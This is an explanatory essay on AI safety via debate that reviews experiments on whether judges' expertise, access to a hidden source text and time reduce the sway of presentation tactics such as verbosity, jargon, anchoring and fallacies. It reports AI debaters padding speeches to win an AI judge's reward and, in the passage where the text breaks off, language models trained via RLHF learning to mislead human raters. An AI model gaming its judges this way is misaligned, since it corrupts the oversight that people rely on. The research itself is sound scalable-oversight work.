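# How a Judge's Expertise, Access to the Source and Time Change the Effect of Presentation in AI Debate

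## What does it mean for expertise, access or time to change the effect of presentation?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their answers. Two debaters, usually copies of one AI model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, chooses between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents the method as a way to train AI. The debater who wins gets the reward, so if honest arguments tend to win, training should make the models more honest. This depends on the empirical claim that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

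But judges can prefer a side for other reasons. A long speech looks thorough, technical vocabulary sounds expert, and the first speaker frames the dispute. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The critic's speeches grew longer and won almost every time until the researchers capped speech length.

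We might hope that presentation has less sway over a judge who knows the subject, can look things up, or has longer to think. Checking this takes more care than it seems to, because most debate experiments report how often judges are right, which is different from how easily presentation sways them.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

To test debate, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer unaided but whose answers the researchers know, so that they can mark the verdicts. They usually do this by hiding a text from the judge. In a hidden-passage debate, both debaters have read a long story, and the judge sees only their arguments and the short quotations they choose to reveal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates of this kind among 19 people, most of them student debaters, who took turns arguing and judging.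 The debaters were experts only in that they had read the story, so an intelligent person who had not read it could stand in for a supervisor who knows less than the AI.

This gap between what the debaters know and what the judge can see or check is called information asymmetry. The judge can still rely on some quotations, which the debate software highlights after matching them word for word against the story. Irving and colleagues had foreseen the need for such evidence, since a debate over whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

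Most of the stories come from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, built to test reading comprehension in AI models. The passages, many of them old science fiction, average about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), and each question has four options. One group of readers had 45 seconds to skim or search the passage for each question, and another had no time limit. The HARD subset, about half of the 6,737 questions, contains those that most of the hurried readers got wrong and the unhurried readers got right. Debate researchers mostly use these questions and keep two of the options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Since the stories are fiction, judges almost never know the answer beforehand. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55%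 chance of being right.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will have 50% accuracy. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of today's training on human feedback, where an AI can learn to sound truthful to raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones.

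Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that hiding the passage limits the judge artificially. Future AI systems will probably reason better than their supervisors as well as having read more, and giving a judge a document does not make up for weaker mathematical ability. Their study includes added tasks in mathematics, science and logic where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, defend hiding the text on practical grounds, since a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the transcript and work out the answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing and relied on a gap in knowledge instead. Their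 human judges read debates on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. The judges stated an opinion beforehand so that the researchers could separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already believed.

The objection is fair about debate in general. But hiding the passage is useful for studying source access, because an experimenter can give judges some access to it, a few sentences or a minute and a half at a time, and record the effect on their verdicts.

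### Separating style from correctness

In a hypothetical debate, answer A is right and 60 of 100 judges choose it. An experimenter then adds words to side A's speeches and shows the new version to another 100 judges. This time 70 choose A, so accuracy has risen by ten percentage points. This result doesn't show whether the longer speeches explained the case better or the judges were impressed by their length.

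The remedy is to make another version in which side B, the wrong side, gets the padding. Here are two possible results.

| Which side has the padding | Share choosing A, if length impresses judges | Share choosing A, if detail helps judges |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| A (the right answer) | 70% | 70% |
| B (the wrong answer) | 50% | 70% |
| Presentation effect | 10 points | 0 points |

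In the last column, a longer defence of the wrong answer reveals more of its flaws, so padding B also moves people towards A. The first two rows are the same in both columns, so an experimenter who tested only those rows couldn't tell which column applied.

The presentation effect in the bottom row is half the difference between how often judges choose A when A has the manipulation (here, padding) and how often they choose A when B has it. The effect is (70 − 50) / 2 = 10 points in the first case and (70 − 70) / 2 = 0 in the second. A is the right answer in both versions, so anything that helps judges find the truth raises both percentages equally and cancels out in the subtraction. The difference is halved because moving the padding from B to A takes an advantage from B and also gives it to A.

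Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this measure in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about detective stories and gave each manipulation, such as extra length or jargon, to the side accusing the real culprit in some versions and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others. Each of the 369 participants in their analysis judged one debate. They also report bias-following, which means choosing the manipulated side whether or not it is right. If the right and wrong sides get the manipulation equally often, the rate of bias-following is 50% plus the presentation effect, so a rate of 60% is the same finding as an effect of ten points.

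The order of speeches fits the same scheme. Someone always speaks first, so there is no neutral version to compare with, but the half-difference works just as well without one.

### What a moderator is

Expertise, access and time are possible moderators of the effect of presentation, meaning that they may make it larger or smaller. The psychologists Baron and Kenny (1986) defined a moderator as a variable that affects the direction or strength of the relation between a predictor and an outcome. *Moderator Variables* (Kenny, 2018) gives the example of a psychotherapy that relieves depression more in men than in women, so gender moderates the therapy's effect.

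In a statistical model a moderator usually appears as an interaction, a term that multiplies the cause by the condition. A verdict has only two possible values, so the model adds up influences on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which has no floor or ceiling. Adding Kenny's product term to the equation that Liu and colleagues fitted gives:

logit P(A) = α + βX + γM + δXM

P(A) is the probability that the judge chooses A, and "logit" means that the model works with its log-odds. The other symbols are these:

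- X records which side has the manipulation: +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither.
- M is the judge's condition, for instance 0 for a judge who cannot see the source and 1 for a judge who can.
- α is the lean towards A when M is 0 and neither side has the manipulation.
- β is the push towards the manipulated side among judges without the source.
- γ is how far the source moves judges towards A when neither side has the manipulation. If A always stands for the right answer, γ is the gain in accuracy. If A is just the label of the first speaker, accuracy needs a term of its own.
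- δ is the moderation, the amount by which the push changes when the judge gets the source.

The push is therefore β for a judge without the source and β + δ for a judge with it. If β is 0.4, a δ of −0.4 would mean that access removes the effect, and a δ of −0.2 would mean that access halves it. A δ of zero would mean that access makes no difference to the push. A positive δ would mean that the better-equipped judge is easier to sway. This could happen, for example, with expertise, if someone who half-knows a subject finds its jargon more impressive than a complete outsider does.

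### A more accurate judge can be just as easy to sway

In the equation, γ and δ can vary independently. We can return to the invented debate, where A is right, and let some of the judges read the story.

| Judges | Choose A when A has the padding | Choose A when B has the padding | Accuracy | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 70% | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| With the source | 95% | 75% | 85% | 10 points |

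Accuracy has jumped from 60% to 85%, and the pull of the padding is exactly what it was.

Suppose there are 100 judges, none of whom reacts against padding. Without the source, 50 would choose A, the correct answer, wherever the padding was, 30 would choose B regardless, and 20 would choose whichever side was longer. With the source, those numbers become 75, 5 and 20. Reading the story corrects 25 judges who would have been wrong regardless of padding, but it doesn't change the 20 who follow the padding. Source access therefore makes the judges much more accurate, yet a debater in training would still gain the same ten points by padding.

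(On the log-odds scale δ comes out at about +0.5 for these figures, not zero, because ten points take a bigger push near 85% than near 60%. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a paper on how people judge repeated statements, makes the general point that two factors can simply add up on one scale and interact on another. On neither scale has the source protected anyone here.)

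The presentation effect can also disappear while accuracy stays the same. A judge who has learned to discount length, but knows no more about the story than before, might choose A 60% of the time whichever side has the padding. In a balanced experiment, the padding favors the right answer as often as the wrong one, so average accuracy can look healthy or stable even while style determines a fifth of the verdicts.

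Much of the research on debate therefore bears on this question only indirectly. Researchers who vary access and report accuracy have estimated γ, and those who vary style while keeping every judge in the same condition have estimated β. Estimating δ requires varying style and comparing judges in different conditions within one experiment, which few researchers have done.

### The conditions that researchers vary

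Source access has four levels. At the lowest, the judge sees the arguments and none of the text, as in the detective debates of Liu and colleagues. At the second, the judge also sees selected quotations. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the two debaters together could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round. At the third, the judge has the whole text for a limited time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people had 90 seconds with the passage alongside the arguments. At the fourth, the judge has the whole text without a time limit. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both tested AI judges that read the full text instead of a debate. Those tests give a ceiling for accuracy but can't show an effect of presentation, because the judges saw no speeches.

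Time can mean time to read the arguments, time to search the source, or the number of debate rounds. Liu and colleagues set a minimum reading time, with a countdown on each speech to stop people clicking through. Search time varied between 60 and 120 seconds in the pilot rounds of the 90-second experiment. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments to the earlier design, while Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop and slightly reduced the judge's score for each extra round. Adding rounds can also increase the judge's access to the source, because each new round can bring new quotations. If a debate ran long enough, the debaters could reveal the entire story.

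Expertise is even harder to define. It usually means knowledge of the subject, which separates a specialist from a lay judge, but judges can differ very little in their knowledge of the fictional stories in QuALITY. It can also mean practice at judging, or familiarity with rhetorical tricks, which makes a judge quicker to spot one. Liu and colleagues asked participants to rate their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the bias at work in the debate they had read.

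An experimenter can randomly assign who sees the source and for how long, but not who has spent years judging debates. Kenny warns that a moderator the researcher did not manipulate may be only a proxy for something correlated with it, and experienced debate judges may well be better educated than other people, or faster readers. Interactions are also hard to detect. Kenny estimates that a study needs 316 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction he would consider large, so a small experiment that doesn't find that expertise changes the effect of presentation is weak evidence that it has no such influence.

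## How far does presentation sway human judges who never see the source?

A judge who sees none of the source can only check one debater's speeches against the other's, so presentation should be able to influence the verdict a lot. Liu and colleagues tested this by rewriting one side's speeches and counting how many verdicts changed. They found a shift of almost nine percentage points towards the rewritten side. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their hidden-passage debates and attributed only a handful to style. These results need not conflict, because the first measures how far rewriting shifts verdicts and the second counts the errors attributed to style.

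### Debates about four small crimes

The detective stories come from *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022), a reasoning test for AI models built from 191 short mysteries on the website 5 Minute Mystery. A typical story is about 1,200 words long, and the reader has to name the culprit, usually from four suspects. Even with the whole story in front of them, readers solve only 47% of the mysteries on average, while guessing would solve about 24%.

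Liu and colleagues chose four stories without serious crimes, about a missing school quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase stolen on a train and a stolen football trophy. In each debate, one AI debater accuses the real culprit and the other accuses the innocent suspect whom the website's readers found most suspicious. Both debaters retell the story, then make their cases, then rebut each other. They may choose and interpret facts but not invent them. The whole debate is 600 to 850 words long.

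The researchers first generated a plain version of each debate. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- Anchoring: the speaker sets up one incriminating point as the thing to judge everything else by, and keeps returning to it.
- Fallacies: the speaker connects the facts to the conclusion by bad reasoning, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options.
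- Jargon: the speaker describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language. In one of the researchers' examples, a witness's slip about timing becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- Verbosity: the speaker adds a second reason, with its own supporting facts.

Each manipulation had two versions for each side. Including the plain debates, there were 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

The researchers recruited 400 judges through Prolific, a site that supplies participants for online studies. They dropped two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute, which left 369. The judges lived in 35 countries and spent about 15 minutes on the task. They earned an extra $0.50 for a correct verdict.

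### The shift towards the manipulated side

| Side with the manipulation | Judges | Share choosing side A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 148 | 66.9% |
| B | 149 | 49.7% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |

The presentation effect is half the gap between the first two rows, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). Moving the manipulation from one side to the other changed about 17 verdicts in every 100. The researchers registered this effect as their main hypothesis before collecting data, but they added the rule about fast readers later.

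The bottom row is odd. Judges chose A slightly more often when neither side had a manipulation than when A had one, so on a literal reading the manipulations helped only side B. With 72 judges and a single plain debate per story, this could easily be chance, and the half-difference doesn't need a plain version anyway. (Side A always spoke first, which may be why it was ahead overall. But it also accused the same suspect in every version of a story, so the advantage of speaking first is mixed up with the strength of A's case.)

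The published figures also imply that the judges were right only about 51% of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the manipulations had no effect. It also means that the debates as a whole barely helped people find the culprit. Lay judges of short AI debates did a little better in an experiment by Carro and colleagues, where accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it.

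The separate estimates for the four manipulations are much less certain than the overall figure:

| Manipulation | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |

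All four effects point the same way, but none is statistically significant alone. A test found no significant differences among them (p = .956), so the data don't show that length works better than jargon. The data are consistent with four equal effects, but also with three real effects and one of zero.

### Judges who reasoned from physical evidence

After giving a verdict, judges could explain it, and 242 left an explanation the researchers could code. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% of the others (86 of 186). Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards physical evidence might help them.

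I would not put much weight on this, and the breakdown by story shows why.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the necklace story, where the thief's pointed heels had dented the bedroom carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. The pattern was reversed in the quarterback story, where 12 of the 19 who cited it were right, compared with 31 of the 41 who didn't. Only three judges cited physical evidence in the other two stories. It is also unclear whether the evidence led judges to the right answer, since the dents point to the real thief and a judge who had already settled on her for any reason would naturally mention them.

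Citing physical evidence did not protect judges from the manipulations. In manipulated debates, 69% of the judges who cited it chose the manipulated side (31 of 45), compared with 62% of all the judges who gave an explanation (121 of 196). Judges who cited inconsistencies seemed to resist better, since only two of the eight chose the manipulated side, but eight people are too few to support a conclusion.

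### What the 8.6 points include

Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side, compared with its verdict on the plain version, and none moved away. They regenerated the debates that failed until they had versions that passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already swayed at least one model, and unscreened jargon or padding might have less effect. The screened figure may be more relevant to training, because a debater that learns from its wins goes through a similar selection. But screening can also select for things other than style, such as a rewrite that happens to explain the case more clearly.

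Two of the manipulations deliberately changed the content. Verbosity lengthened the argument from three sentences to five and the rebuttal from five to seven, adding real facts from the story. A judge who moves towards the side with two reasons instead of one may be responding sensibly to the evidence. Anchoring changed which point came first and was repeated later. Jargon comes closest to changing only style, since it renames the facts and adds none, while the fallacies keep the facts but change the reasoning. Pooling jargon and fallacies gives a shift of about seven points across 151 judges, which by a rough calculation falls just short of statistical significance. So there is good evidence that something about the manipulated speeches affects judges, but weaker evidence that wording alone does.

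Equal word limits would stop a debater from winning by adding reasons, but not from winning by using jargon.

The experiment also removed debate's main defence against bad arguments, the opponent's rebuttal. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's exactly as they were in the plain version. This is good experimental practice because only one thing changes, but it meant the opponent could not point out that the jargon was empty or that the choice between two options was a false one. In a live debate a good opponent would do so, and the effect might shrink.

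Then there are the stories, of which there were only four. The statistical model treats the 369 verdicts as independent and has no term for differences between stories, so the interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points tells us what other judges might do with these same debates. It tells us less about a fifth story, let alone a dispute about science. And the stories differed a great deal, as the accuracy of the judges who explained their verdicts shows. The website's records give a rough comparison with people who had read the story:

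| Story | Debate judges who chose the culprit | Readers' guilty votes for the culprit, out of those for culprit or rival |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | 72% | 84% |
| Necklace | 66% | 53% |
| Trophy | 51% | 86% |
| Briefcase | 29% | 58% |

In the trophy story, the innocent rival was on stage in front of the whole school when the trophy vanished. Most readers cleared him, but the debate judges were evenly split. In the necklace story, the judges did better than the readers, perhaps because a debater pointed out heel marks that readers can easily miss.

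The readers were mystery fans choosing among all the suspects, so the columns are only loosely comparable. More importantly, the readers saw no debate, and nobody judged the speeches with the story in hand. The table suggests that having the story would have made judges more accurate, but it can't show whether they would also have been harder to sway.

### Skilled human debaters and a judge who can ask questions

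Michael and colleagues gave their judges much more help. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with a background in legal argument. The two debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, so neither could frame the dispute first. They then took turns of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. Between rounds the judge could ask questions, press a debater on a weak point and state a probability for each answer. A scoring rule rewarded judges for honest probabilities, and they learned the right answer after each debate.

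Judges were right 84% of the time in 154 of these debates and 74% of the time in 96 consultancies. The difference is only just significant (p = .04), and remains so after adjusting for who was judging (p = .049). The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies started months after the debates and involved a somewhat different mix of people.

The ten-point gap measures the value of having an opponent, not the effect of presentation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes part of the gap to debaters finding the relevant evidence for the judge.

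 The paper, published in 2026, points to the smaller advantage of debate in experiments where the judge can see the passage.

Michael and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4, a much clumsier arguer than the students, took the experts' part. In consultancy, judges were less accurate with the students (74%) than with GPT-4 (80%), and human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If polished argument mostly misled judges, accuracy should have been lower with the students in debate too, but it was higher, at 84% compared with 78% for GPT-4. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are what we would expect if an opponent can neutralise much of a skilled speaker's advantage.

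### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

The researchers then read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes. One case could have several tags. These are the ones that bear most on presentation:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
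| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge decided on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

An accuracy of 84% in 154 debates leaves about 24 wrong verdicts, and the percentages fit that number exactly. So the 8% for rhetoric and style is two debates, and the 13% for superficial behaviour is three. Since the tags can overlap, style in a broad sense contributed to between three and five wrong verdicts. Inattention contributed to nine and the honest debater's poor use of evidence to eleven. (Other tags include ending the debate too early.)

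The numbers are so small that one more case of rhetoric would have raised its share from 8% to 13%. The coders were also members of the research team, some of whom had debated and judged in the experiment. The table still suggests that these judges erred mainly because they missed points or never heard them.

### Why the two studies need not conflict

The tags cover only wrong verdicts. If a judge sides with the right answer because its defender speaks fluently, the verdict is correct and nobody looks for a cause. Liu and colleagues catch these cases because they applied the manipulation to the right side as often as to the wrong one.

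One of the published transcripts shows that a correct verdict can hide a judge's mistake. The question was why a Russian spy in a science fiction story sold weapons to some Cubans. After the opening speeches, the judge leaned 70% towards the wrong answer, complaining that the honest debater's evidence never mentioned weapons. The debater protested that it had, and in the next round the judge apologised and ended up 99% sure of the right answer. The error counts leave out this lapse because the final verdict was correct, but the table would have listed it as inattention if the judge had stopped after one round.

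Coders can also tag only what they can see, and the effect of style is rarely visible. Liu and colleagues coded 194 explanations from the manipulated detective debates, of which 13 alluded to a bias and 19 to a flaw in someone's reasoning. The other 162 mentioned neither, although 64% of those judges had sided with the manipulated debater. One judge praised the padded side as more persuasive about the colonel's large pockets, which sounds like a remark about evidence. A coder looking for causes in the debates of Michael and colleagues might well classify such a case as false intuition or inattention to the other side.

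To estimate roughly how many style errors to expect, suppose that the push in the detective debates, 0.37 on the log-odds scale, also operated in all 154 hidden-passage debates. Suppose too that it favoured the right side in half of them and the wrong side in the other half, and that judges would otherwise have been right 84% of the time. Accuracy would then be about 88% where style favoured the right side and 78% where it favoured the wrong side. The presentation effect would be half that gap, or five points. This is smaller than 8.6 because the same push changes fewer verdicts when judges are already fairly sure of the answer.

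This would cause about four extra wrong verdicts in the 77 debates where style favoured the wrong side, close to the three to five that the coders tagged. In the other 77, it would cause about three extra correct verdicts, which the coders had no reason to examine. Overall accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point.

The close match is partly luck. Nobody told the student debaters to use jargon or fallacies, and the character limit kept either side from overwhelming the other with long arguments, so the push in their debates was probably weaker than 0.37. The coders also probably missed some cases. But a low count of style errors is compatible with a presentation effect of several points, and we can't determine from the error tags whether the true effect on those judges was five points or close to zero.

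## Does being able to read the source, even briefly, weaken the pull of presentation?

The judges of the detective debates couldn't check what they read. If they had been given the story alongside the speeches, they might have looked up the disputed facts and paid less attention to the jargon and padding. Two experiments from 2022 come close to testing this, because their judges had the arguments and the passage together for a few minutes. Those judges still chose the side with the longer argument slightly more often. But neither main experiment had a group who read the same arguments without the passage, so we can't tell whether access weakened that preference.

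### Ninety seconds with the passage

For their single-turn experiment, which had no rebuttals, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had up to 500 characters (about 80 words) and came with one to three snippets, which are short extracts from the passage. Each writer defended the right answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

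The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a reading test. A judge read the question and two possible answers, then started a 90-second timer that opened the whole passage. What else appeared depended on the condition:

- Passage: nothing else.
- Passage and snippets: the extracts for both answers, each of which the judge could click to see in context.
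- Passage, snippets and arguments: the extracts and both written arguments.

Judges moved between the three conditions but never saw the same question twice. The exact accuracies are in an appendix table, which groups the questions by who had found the wrong answer tempting when QuALITY's creators tested them:

| Readers tempted by the wrong answer | Passage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
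|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half the questions belong in the top row, so overall accuracy must have been between 65% and 69% with the passage alone, about 73% when snippets were added, and 70% or 71% when arguments were added too. Snippets helped, but accuracy was a little lower in every row with the arguments than without them.

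The judges may not have read the arguments very carefully. Their median time on a question rose only from 54 to 57 seconds when they were shown the arguments, although two arguments of the maximum length would take an ordinary reader about 40 seconds to read. Most judges must have skimmed them, or read them instead of searching the passage.

### Longer arguments won slightly more often

In the same appendices, Parrish and colleagues also measured the effect of presentation. For each answer, they compared how often judges chose it when they saw the arguments with how often other judges chose it when they saw only the passage. This removes the appeal that some answers have on a quick skim, regardless of the arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument was associated with a rise of about 1.2 percentage points in how often judges chose its answer (p = .001).

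Suppose judges with only the passage would split evenly between answers A and B, and A's argument has 80 words while B's has 50. At 1.2 points for every 10 words, the 30-word difference predicts a shift of 3.6 points, so 53.6% of judges would choose A. With the lengths swapped, 46.4% would. If length itself causes the shift, the presentation effect is half the gap between these shares, or 3.6 points. Arguments were limited to about 80 words, so differences much larger than 30 must have been rare, and length probably decided few verdicts here.

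This is smaller than the 11.1 points that Liu and colleagues estimated for verbosity among judges with no access to the story, but their padding was also longer, at four sentences in total. If each sentence had 20 words, the padding was 80 words long, and at the rate of 1.2 points per ten words the expected shift would be 9.6 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because the verbosity estimate is very uncertain and the texts and judges were different. But it gives no sign that 90 seconds with the passage made judges less responsive to each extra word.

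Nobody assigned the lengths at random, however, so the longer arguments may also have contained more reasons or come from more conscientious writers. Still, the right and wrong answers had arguments of about the same length. Length was therefore no guide to the truth, and a judge who simply chose the longer argument would have done no better than guessing. (The researchers report one figure for right and wrong answers together. If extra words helped the right side more than the wrong side, some of the 1.2 points would reflect better explanation.)

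Judges also chose answers with more snippets more often. Each extra snippet was associated with a 4.2-point rise in how often judges chose an answer when they saw the arguments, and a 2.8-point rise when they didn't. Some of this is surely a proper response to evidence, since the snippets are real extracts, but a longer list can also look more thorough without proving more. The 4.2 points may overlap with the effect of length, because the writers discussed their snippets by number and probably needed more words to discuss three than one.

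### Judges who ignored the arguments

The researchers sent a follow-up survey to the workers who had completed at least ten tasks in each condition, and 91 replied. Fifty-one said they used the arguments. Another 21 distrusted the arguments and ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The researchers couldn't classify the other 19. Judges learned the right answer after every question, so they had many chances to see that a convincing argument could be wrong.

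A judge who ignores the arguments can't be swayed by their style, but can't benefit from good reasoning either. An honest debater might explain that a quoted threat was a joke, or that a character was lying, and a judge who doesn't read the arguments will miss it. This may be why judges who ignored the arguments were no more accurate than those who read them.

If 23% of all the judges ignored the arguments, length couldn't have affected them, and the average of 1.2 points per ten words would understate its effect on the other 77%. Among those who read the arguments, the effect would be 1.2 / 0.77, or about 1.6 points per ten words. The effect of the 30-word difference on them would then be 4.7 points instead of 3.6. Any benefit from a good explanation would be understated in the same proportion.

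Access to the passage could reduce the effect of presentation (a negative δ in the statistical model) without making judges better at spotting bad arguments, because they could rely on the passage instead. Michael and colleagues suspect that this happened, since a judge who can skim the passage may learn more from it than from the arguments and pay the arguments little attention.

A better use of access would be to check the arguments against the passage. Accuracy was no higher with arguments than with snippets alone, though it should have been if judges had done this successfully, because the misleading arguments would have failed the check more often. Sam Bowman, who worked on the experiment, wrote in a reply to a reader of his blog post *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022) that one of the two arguments was usually quite misleading but that judges couldn't reliably tell which under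 the time limit. Ninety seconds seems to be long enough to search the passage hurriedly, but too short to check two arguments against it.

### Counter-arguments and a five-minute limit

A weakness of the single-turn experiment is that nobody pointed out the flaws in the misleading argument. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired ten new writers to counter the existing arguments. The judges, who were the best 16 of 32 pilot participants, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could read the passage. They judged each question twice, before and after seeing the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, they saw the passage and snippets but no arguments or counter-arguments.

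Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the first bonus scheme, abstaining paid best for a judge who was less than 60% sure. The judges were more confident than the researchers expected, so the researchers raised this threshold to 75% in a later scheme.

| Incentive to abstain | Judgment | Without arguments: correct / wrong | With arguments: correct / wrong |
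|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | First | 74.8% / 17.1% | 72.8% / 20.4% |
| Weak | Second | 74.8% / 17.5% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| Strong | First | 63.3% / 13.7% | 60.6% / 13.3% |
| Strong | Second | 66.7% / 13.7% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

(The judges abstained on the rest.)

Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments made a significant difference to accuracy. This is fairly weak evidence of no effect, because the published statistics imply that the analysis of confidence included only 13 judges. In a sample that the researchers read closely, between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they were attacking.

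The arguments seemed to affect confidence when the incentive to abstain was weak. Judges who saw them were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Among those who chose a side at the first judgment, 78% were right with arguments and 81% without. When abstaining paid better, both figures were 82%. Perhaps judges who are only slightly persuaded follow a plausible argument when abstaining would cost them money, and abstain when it wouldn't. If so, a stronger incentive to abstain could limit the influence of style as well as of honest mistakes, but the researchers varied neither the wording nor the length of the arguments, so the figures can't separate the two.

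The effect of reading the source may depend on the type of question. Some questions had one clearly right answer, and its defenders could point to facts in the passage. Others asked about matters such as the story's mood, where the two sides were more evenly matched. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debates about short stories, commented on Bowman's post that people often can't say which details of style or word choice gave them an impression, so they can't defend it in a debate. A judge who looks through the passage may settle a factual question in a minute. On a question of mood, there may be no sentence that settles it, which makes the better-written argument more likely to win.

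After the pilot, 28 judges answered a survey about how they had decided. Many relied on the snippets, and several said they chose the option with the more detailed answers. This matches the effect of length in the single-turn experiment. But pilot judges gave their first two verdicts on each question without the passage and opened it only for the third, so some may have been describing how they decided before they could check anything.

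The pilot's design suits this question better than that of either main experiment, because the same person judged the same arguments first without the source and then with it. If judges' preference for longer arguments shrank once they could read the passage, that would be evidence that access weakens the pull of presentation, though imperfect evidence, since people may stick to a verdict they have already given. The researchers instead used the pilot to select the best judges and to decide on the five-minute limit.

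### Why debates with a hidden passage did better

These null results for judges who could read the passage seem odd, because arguments have helped judges who couldn't. In the study by Michael and colleagues, such judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between AI models, 88% of the verdicts were right, compared with 78% in consultancy and 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

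The results differ partly because the experiments compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with a passage and well-chosen extracts, which are a strong alternative. A consultant who is wrong half the time is a much weaker one. Neither hidden-passage study showed human judges the quotations without the arguments, so we can't tell how well they would have done with the quotations alone. Michael and colleagues also point out that the raw accuracies aren't comparable, because the researchers selected their questions differently.

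Michael and colleagues also offer three explanations based on the debate format: their judges could ask questions, their debates could run longer, and their judges couldn't see the passage. Each might explain the difference in accuracy, but they have different implications for style.

Judge questions probably explain little, since Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy in debates with and without them. A judge could in principle use a question to look past style, such as by asking a debater to restate jargon in plain words. But neither team measured whether questions reduce the pull of presentation.

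The argument for longer debates is that a debater who may have to face another round has more reason not to lie. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, commented on Bowman's post that he strongly suspected debates with more turns could handle these questions. In the two-turn experiment, the original writers never had to answer the attacks on their arguments. However, Khan and colleagues' debates reached high accuracy even though they always stopped after three rounds, so a debate doesn't have to be open-ended to be accurate. More rounds affect style only indirectly, since an opponent could use them to expose empty phrases but also to add some of their own.

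The hidden passage is the difference that bears most directly on style. Judges who can't see the source know it only through what the debaters write and quote. This gives good arguments more influence on the verdict, which helps explain why debate improves accuracy in these experiments, but it should also give more influence to a confident tone or an impressive list of reasons. Attributing both effects to the hidden passage is an inference, because neither hidden-passage study gave any judges both a debate and the passage.

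### A persuasive adviser beside an open passage

Stronger evidence that people can be misled with the source in front of them comes from outside debate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers up to three minutes with a QuALITY passage, two possible answers, and an AI model's argument for one of them. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The arguments came from a model before and after this training, in which a program that imitated human raters supplied the reward.

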